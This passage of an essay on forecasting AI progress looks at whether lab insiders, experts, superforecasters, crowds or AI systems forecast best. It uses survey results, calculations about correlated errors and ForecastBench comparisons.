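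For a fair test, researchers would ask current lab staff, former staff and academics for private probabilities on the same questions on the same day, then compare the groups' accuracy with each other and with a simple trend. Independent organisations would have to measure the outcomes. Questions about a lab's own products would need a separate score, because its staff can influence the outcomes. If inside information improves forecasts, current staff should have the largest advantage on questions about the next few months, and former staff should lose their advantage as their knowledge ages.

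The test would need many questions. Suppose insiders' Brier scores are better by 0.05 on average, and the difference between the groups varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.15. Detecting the advantage reliably would take about 70 independent questions:

(2.8 × 0.15 ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 71

If the advantage is only 0.02, the number rises to about 440. AI questions are seldom independent, so the real numbers would be higher.

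Testing forecasters on short-term questions would not settle whether their long-term forecasts are right. Epoch AI found that people who expected HLMI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores for 2025, so if those predictions were wrong, that would count somewhat against their long-term forecasts. But some people expect HLMI late because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards it, and they could predict every score correctly and still be wrong about the date.

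Even if lab staff clearly forecast better than academics, that would not show that private information was the reason, since labs may hire people who are better at forecasting AI. To separate the two explanations, a lab could give a randomly chosen half of a group of academics a confidential briefing on its unreleased models and recent training runs, and the whole group would then forecast the same outcomes. If the briefed academics did no better, governments would have less reason to defer to insiders. Labs would be reluctant to share so much, but Sarma and colleagues have proposed that a trusted consortium give regulators or independent evaluators access to similar internal data. The same arrangement could make the experiment possible.

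## Is there a large pool of well-informed forecasters?

Lab staff may not forecast much better than outsiders, and there are too few of them to consult on every question. Many people will give a date for HLMI without the knowledge or practice to give a good one, so the thousands who respond to surveys such as ESPAI are not necessarily good alternatives.

### What a good forecaster needs

A forecaster of AI progress needs current knowledge of AI systems, because someone who last looked closely a year ago will start from outdated information. Practice at forecasting also matters, preferably with scored results. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours points out that people can publish AI papers by specialising in one type of algorithm, without being well calibrated or good at judging trends across the field. Even knowledgeable, practised forecasters need to spend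 time on the particular question. A group will be much more accurate than one of its members only if they don't all make the same errors.

Most experts who answer surveys seem to spend little time on each question. The median LEAP expert spent 44 minutes on a survey of five or six questions, or about eight minutes per question. That may be enough for someone who has followed the subject for years, especially since LEAP's organisers supply background information, but it leaves little time to consider what might break a trend.

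In ESPAI's 2023 round, only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human machines would arrive. That could still be a lot of people, since the response rate implies that AI Impacts contacted about 18,500 authors, and 7.6% of them would be about 1,400. But the authors who didn't reply may have thought about the question less, and those who have thought about it haven't necessarily practised forecasting.

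The table gives a rough judgement of five groups.

| Group | Current knowledge of AI | Forecasting practice | Time spent on AI forecasts | Independence of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers | Strong in their own area | Rarely scored | Usually minutes | Many people, but they read much of the same research |
| Superforecasters | Varies | Excellent, mostly on geopolitics | About 16 minutes per LEAP question | Different background from AI researchers, but similar methods to each other |
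| Online forecasting communities | Varies widely | Often scored, mostly on short-term questions | Varies widely | Members can often see the group's forecast |
| Specialist AI forecasting groups | Strong | Short but growing record | Often a full-time job | Few groups, with many links between them |
| Frontier-lab staff | Strongest on their own lab's systems | Rarely scored | Little, unless forecasting is part of the job | Shared employers, data and incentives |

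The evidence of skill is clearest for superforecasters. According to Murphy and colleagues, most qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Later research found that they stayed accurate for several years, so they were not just lucky. However, the tournament covered geopolitics, and in XPT superforecasters gave all four AI results lower probabilities than the domain experts did.

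Specialist groups come closest to meeting all four requirements, but they are small and know each other's work. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, says the AI Futures Project explained its AI 2027 models to the company's forecasters in Berkeley. Five of them adapted the models and still concluded that superhuman coders would arrive later than the project had forecast, because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. But adapting a model can easily spread its errors, and the AI Futures Project later found one in its original time-horizon curve.

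The specialists at least check their own forecasts. They first estimated that progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as AI 2027 predicted. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) repeats the comparison and puts the figure at 70–90%. Few professors who give journalists a date for AGI publish similar checks.

### Karnofsky's missing field

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Timelines* that no field of experts studies when transformative AI will arrive. He used the term to mean AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. Forecasting its arrival draws on neuroscience to compare AI models with brains, curve-fitting to project the cost of training, and economic history to judge whether growth could accelerate sharply, and no job or qualification covers all three.

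Karnofsky thought AI researchers had only some of the knowledge needed to forecast AI. He compared relying on them with asking companies that develop solar energy to forecast climate change. He also doubted that AI forecasting suited a university department. He thought it was more like estimating the probability that a candidate will win the next election than like studying how governments and voters interact, as political scientists do.

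Karnofsky argued against ignoring the existing forecasts, because waiting for a mature field could take too long and experts with good objections might not bother to make them until the idea was better known. He put the chance at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Open Philanthropy had asked outside specialists to review most of the reports behind these figures. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a critique of his essay, judged that credible experts had reviewed all but two. But specialists who each check an estimate in their own field, such as a neuroscientist on the brain or an economist on growth, are not a group of people who regularly forecast AI and learn from the results.

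Well-informed forecasters are now easier to find. LEAP gives several hundred experts regular practice, and the AI Futures Project and FutureSearch employ people to make forecasts. METR and Epoch AI publish measurements that make short-term forecasts easier to produce and score. Karnofsky's remark about the lack of an obvious job is less true than it was.

His larger point mostly still holds. Sarma and colleagues wrote in a 2026 RAND review that forecasting AGI from trends in computing power is still a young field with few independent modellers. Each influential model is usually the work of a single team or individual, and other researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, find coding errors or test different assumptions. In weather forecasting and macroeconomics, competing groups have refined their models for decades. The review was not systematic and may have missed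 some work, but a large, mature field would be hard to overlook.

But the lack of a field may matter less than Karnofsky suggests. The political experts in Tetlock's early study belonged to established disciplines, and on average they still did slightly worse than simple rules. Professional status and years of publications help only if people also make clear predictions and learn the results.

### What a crowd can know

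A group can also be well informed even when most of its members aren't. Suppose 1,000 people choose among four answers, and 100 of them know the right one while the other 900 guess at random. The right answer gets about 325 votes and each wrong one about 225, so the group chooses correctly. Random errors cancel in a similar way when people forecast a number, which helps explain why taking the median improved accuracy so much in XPT.

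On this view, it hardly matters that most ESPAI respondents have not thought extensively about HLMI. Metaculus's combined forecasts, for example, have been well calibrated on resolved questions, according to Sarma and colleagues. Despite this record, the platform's median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, though new evidence may have justified the change.

The argument also depends on the uninformed members making different mistakes. If all 900 of them have read the same misleading article, its answer wins by 900 votes to 100, and surveying another 10,000 of its readers won't correct the error.

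### Why headcount can mislead

The benefit of a larger group can be calculated. Suppose each forecaster's error averages zero over many questions and has variance *s*², and any two forecasters' errors have correlation *r*. The average of *n* forecasts combines *n* individual variances with *n*(*n* − 1) shared terms, each equal to *rs*²:

[*ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*²] ÷ *n*² = *s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

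As *n* grows, the part divided by *n* shrinks toward zero, but *s*²*r* stays the same. Dividing *s*² by the variance of the average gives the number of independent forecasters whose average would be equally accurate. The table compares a group of 61, the number of listed computer scientists who took part in LEAP, with a group of 1,580, the number of respondents in ESPAI's 2024 round.

| Assumed correlation | 61 people are worth | 1,580 people are worth |
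|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61 | 1,580 |
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the average of either group's forecasts is about as accurate as the average of two independent forecasts. Its typical error is still 29% smaller than one person's, but averaging ten people already reduces the error by 26%, so the other 1,570 add very little accuracy. They are more useful for showing how opinion is divided and for comparing subgroups.

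The 0.5 is only an assumption. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasting communities and labs share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors, but they don't estimate how strong the correlation is. For a large group with many scored questions, *r* is roughly the mean squared error of the average forecast divided by that of the individual forecasts. If individuals typically miss by 20 points and their average misses by 14, *r* is about (14 ÷ 20)², or 0.49. The questions would have to cover many separate developments, because one surprising model could make everyone wrong on a dozen of them at once. LEAP should eventually have enough results for this calculation.

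Until then, consulting different kinds of people is probably a better use of money than consulting more of the same kind. If two equally accurate groups of 30 have a correlation of 0.5 within each group but only 0.1 between them, their combined average is worth about 3.2 independent forecasters. The average of 1,580 people from one group would be worth less.

### How volunteers have done

Two exercises tested people who chose to take part. The larger set of published results comes from a survey that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and is described in AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). Epoch AI reports that 73% of the 421 respondents claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less, which leaves only about 60 people with more. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, which makes them very different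 from ESPAI's researchers.

The table gives their median forecasts for the end of 2025. Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and about a third of those who answered each question gave a usable one.

| Question | Value when they forecast | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
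| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73.0% |

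For three of the benchmarks, the starting value includes a result that appeared while the survey was open. The medians beat a forecast of no change on every question except the one about public opinion. This is a good performance, although the near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. OpenAI announced o3's high score midway through the survey, and the median was around 30% below the final result before the announcement and around 10% above it afterwards.

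The respondents were also fairly well calibrated. About 77% of the 906 ranges they gave contained the result, close to the expected 80%. However, the revenue ranges were much too narrow or too low, and seven outcomes from a single year are a small sample. The respondents who gave ranges may also have been more careful than those who didn't.

Their forecasts were less impressive on whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the risks from its models. The median forecast was a 60% chance of an increase for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score of these medians was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% each time would have scored.

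Computer scientist Nicholas Carlini got a less encouraging result from readers of his website. He asked them 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, and asked for ranges that would contain the answer 90% of the time. Carlini could not yet check the answers when he wrote *AI forecasting retrospective* (2025), but he could already tell that the ranges were too narrow. On a question about how well AI would do in programming contests, no possible result fell within more than half of the readers' ranges.

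Suppose, for example, that five people say AI will beat between 50% and 70% of contestants, and another five say between 85% and 95%. No result can fall in both ranges, so at least five people must be wrong. If all ten were well calibrated, about 90% of their ranges would contain the result over many questions. Carlini found similar overconfidence on every question, so bad luck on a single one is unlikely to explain it. Anyone unsure about the programming question could have given a range from 0% to 100%.

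The AI Digest respondents may have been better calibrated because they forecast only a year ahead, mostly on benchmarks with recent scores. Carlini's questions reached two to five years ahead and included the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe. A fairly large pool of people does seem able to produce useful combined forecasts of next year's benchmark scores. The evidence for such a pool is much weaker when the question is how AI will affect the world by 2030.

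### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems might enlarge the pool too, since they can answer thousands of questions without getting tired. The Forecasting Research Institute tests them on ForecastBench, a benchmark with new questions every two weeks. Half of the questions come from data series, such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gives an example from this second half, which asks whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030.

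*AIA Forecaster* (November 2025) claimed that an AI system was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench questions. The institute made a similar claim in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system came from Cassi AI, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the superforecasters (*p* = 0.41). The data are therefore compatible with equal accuracy, but also with a modest advantage for either side. The institute described its results as more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

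The human forecasts are a weak point in the comparison. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that 39 superforecasters made forecasts on a single day in July 2024, and that only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. The AI systems have answered different, more recent questions. The institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty but acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it plans to test superforecasters again in autumn 2026.

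Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions and keep revising their answers. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair. ForecastBench's human baseline is the median of those superforecasters' forecasts, which may be less accurate than a team's forecast.

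Another of its examples is less persuasive. Before an interest-rate decision in September 2025, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but a forecast of 92% would have had a Brier score of only 0.006, so one such success is almost no evidence that superforecasters are more accurate than the market.

Good Judgment's most important objection is that AI systems may be copying the market. ForecastBench gives forecasters a recent market price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus examined 527 sets of forecasts and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price on the day the forecasts were due. None was demonstrably more accurate after correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

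Dominus also compared the institute's own baseline models with and without the price. On an index where answering 50% to everything scores 50, the models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price would have scored 70.9. These models lacked the search tools that the best systems use, so the result doesn't show that Cassi's system merely copies the price. The human forecasters also saw the prices.

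Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a Metaculus comparison that is less favourable to AI. By May 2026, standard AI models were approaching the accuracy of the site's ordinary community but were still far behind its professional forecasters. The article adds that the comparison leaves out systems built specially for forecasting.

The superforecasters themselves expected AI to need longer. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports LEAP results published in February 2026, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028 and the median expert expected it to do so by 2030. AI had likely matched the baseline within five months. Matching the baseline isn't the same as beating it, and many superforecasters had said that an early AI win would mean little, but the dates may well prove to be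 another underestimate of AI progress.

Even real parity on ForecastBench would not show that AI systems forecast AI progress well, because the overall score mixes questions on conflict, finance, weather and many other subjects. An AI system also has to search for news of the latest models, because its training data stops before they appear. If many forecasting systems rely on the same few language models and market prices, their errors are likely to be highly correlated, so adding a dozen to the pool may help little more than adding one.

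LEAP offers a good way to find out. The institute could give its questions to several AI systems at the same time as the panel, and show them the same past data as the experts but no market prices or human forecasts. Once the questions resolved, it could check how accurate the systems were and whether they made the same mistakes as the experts. A system slightly less accurate than the panel could still improve the combined forecast if it made different mistakes.
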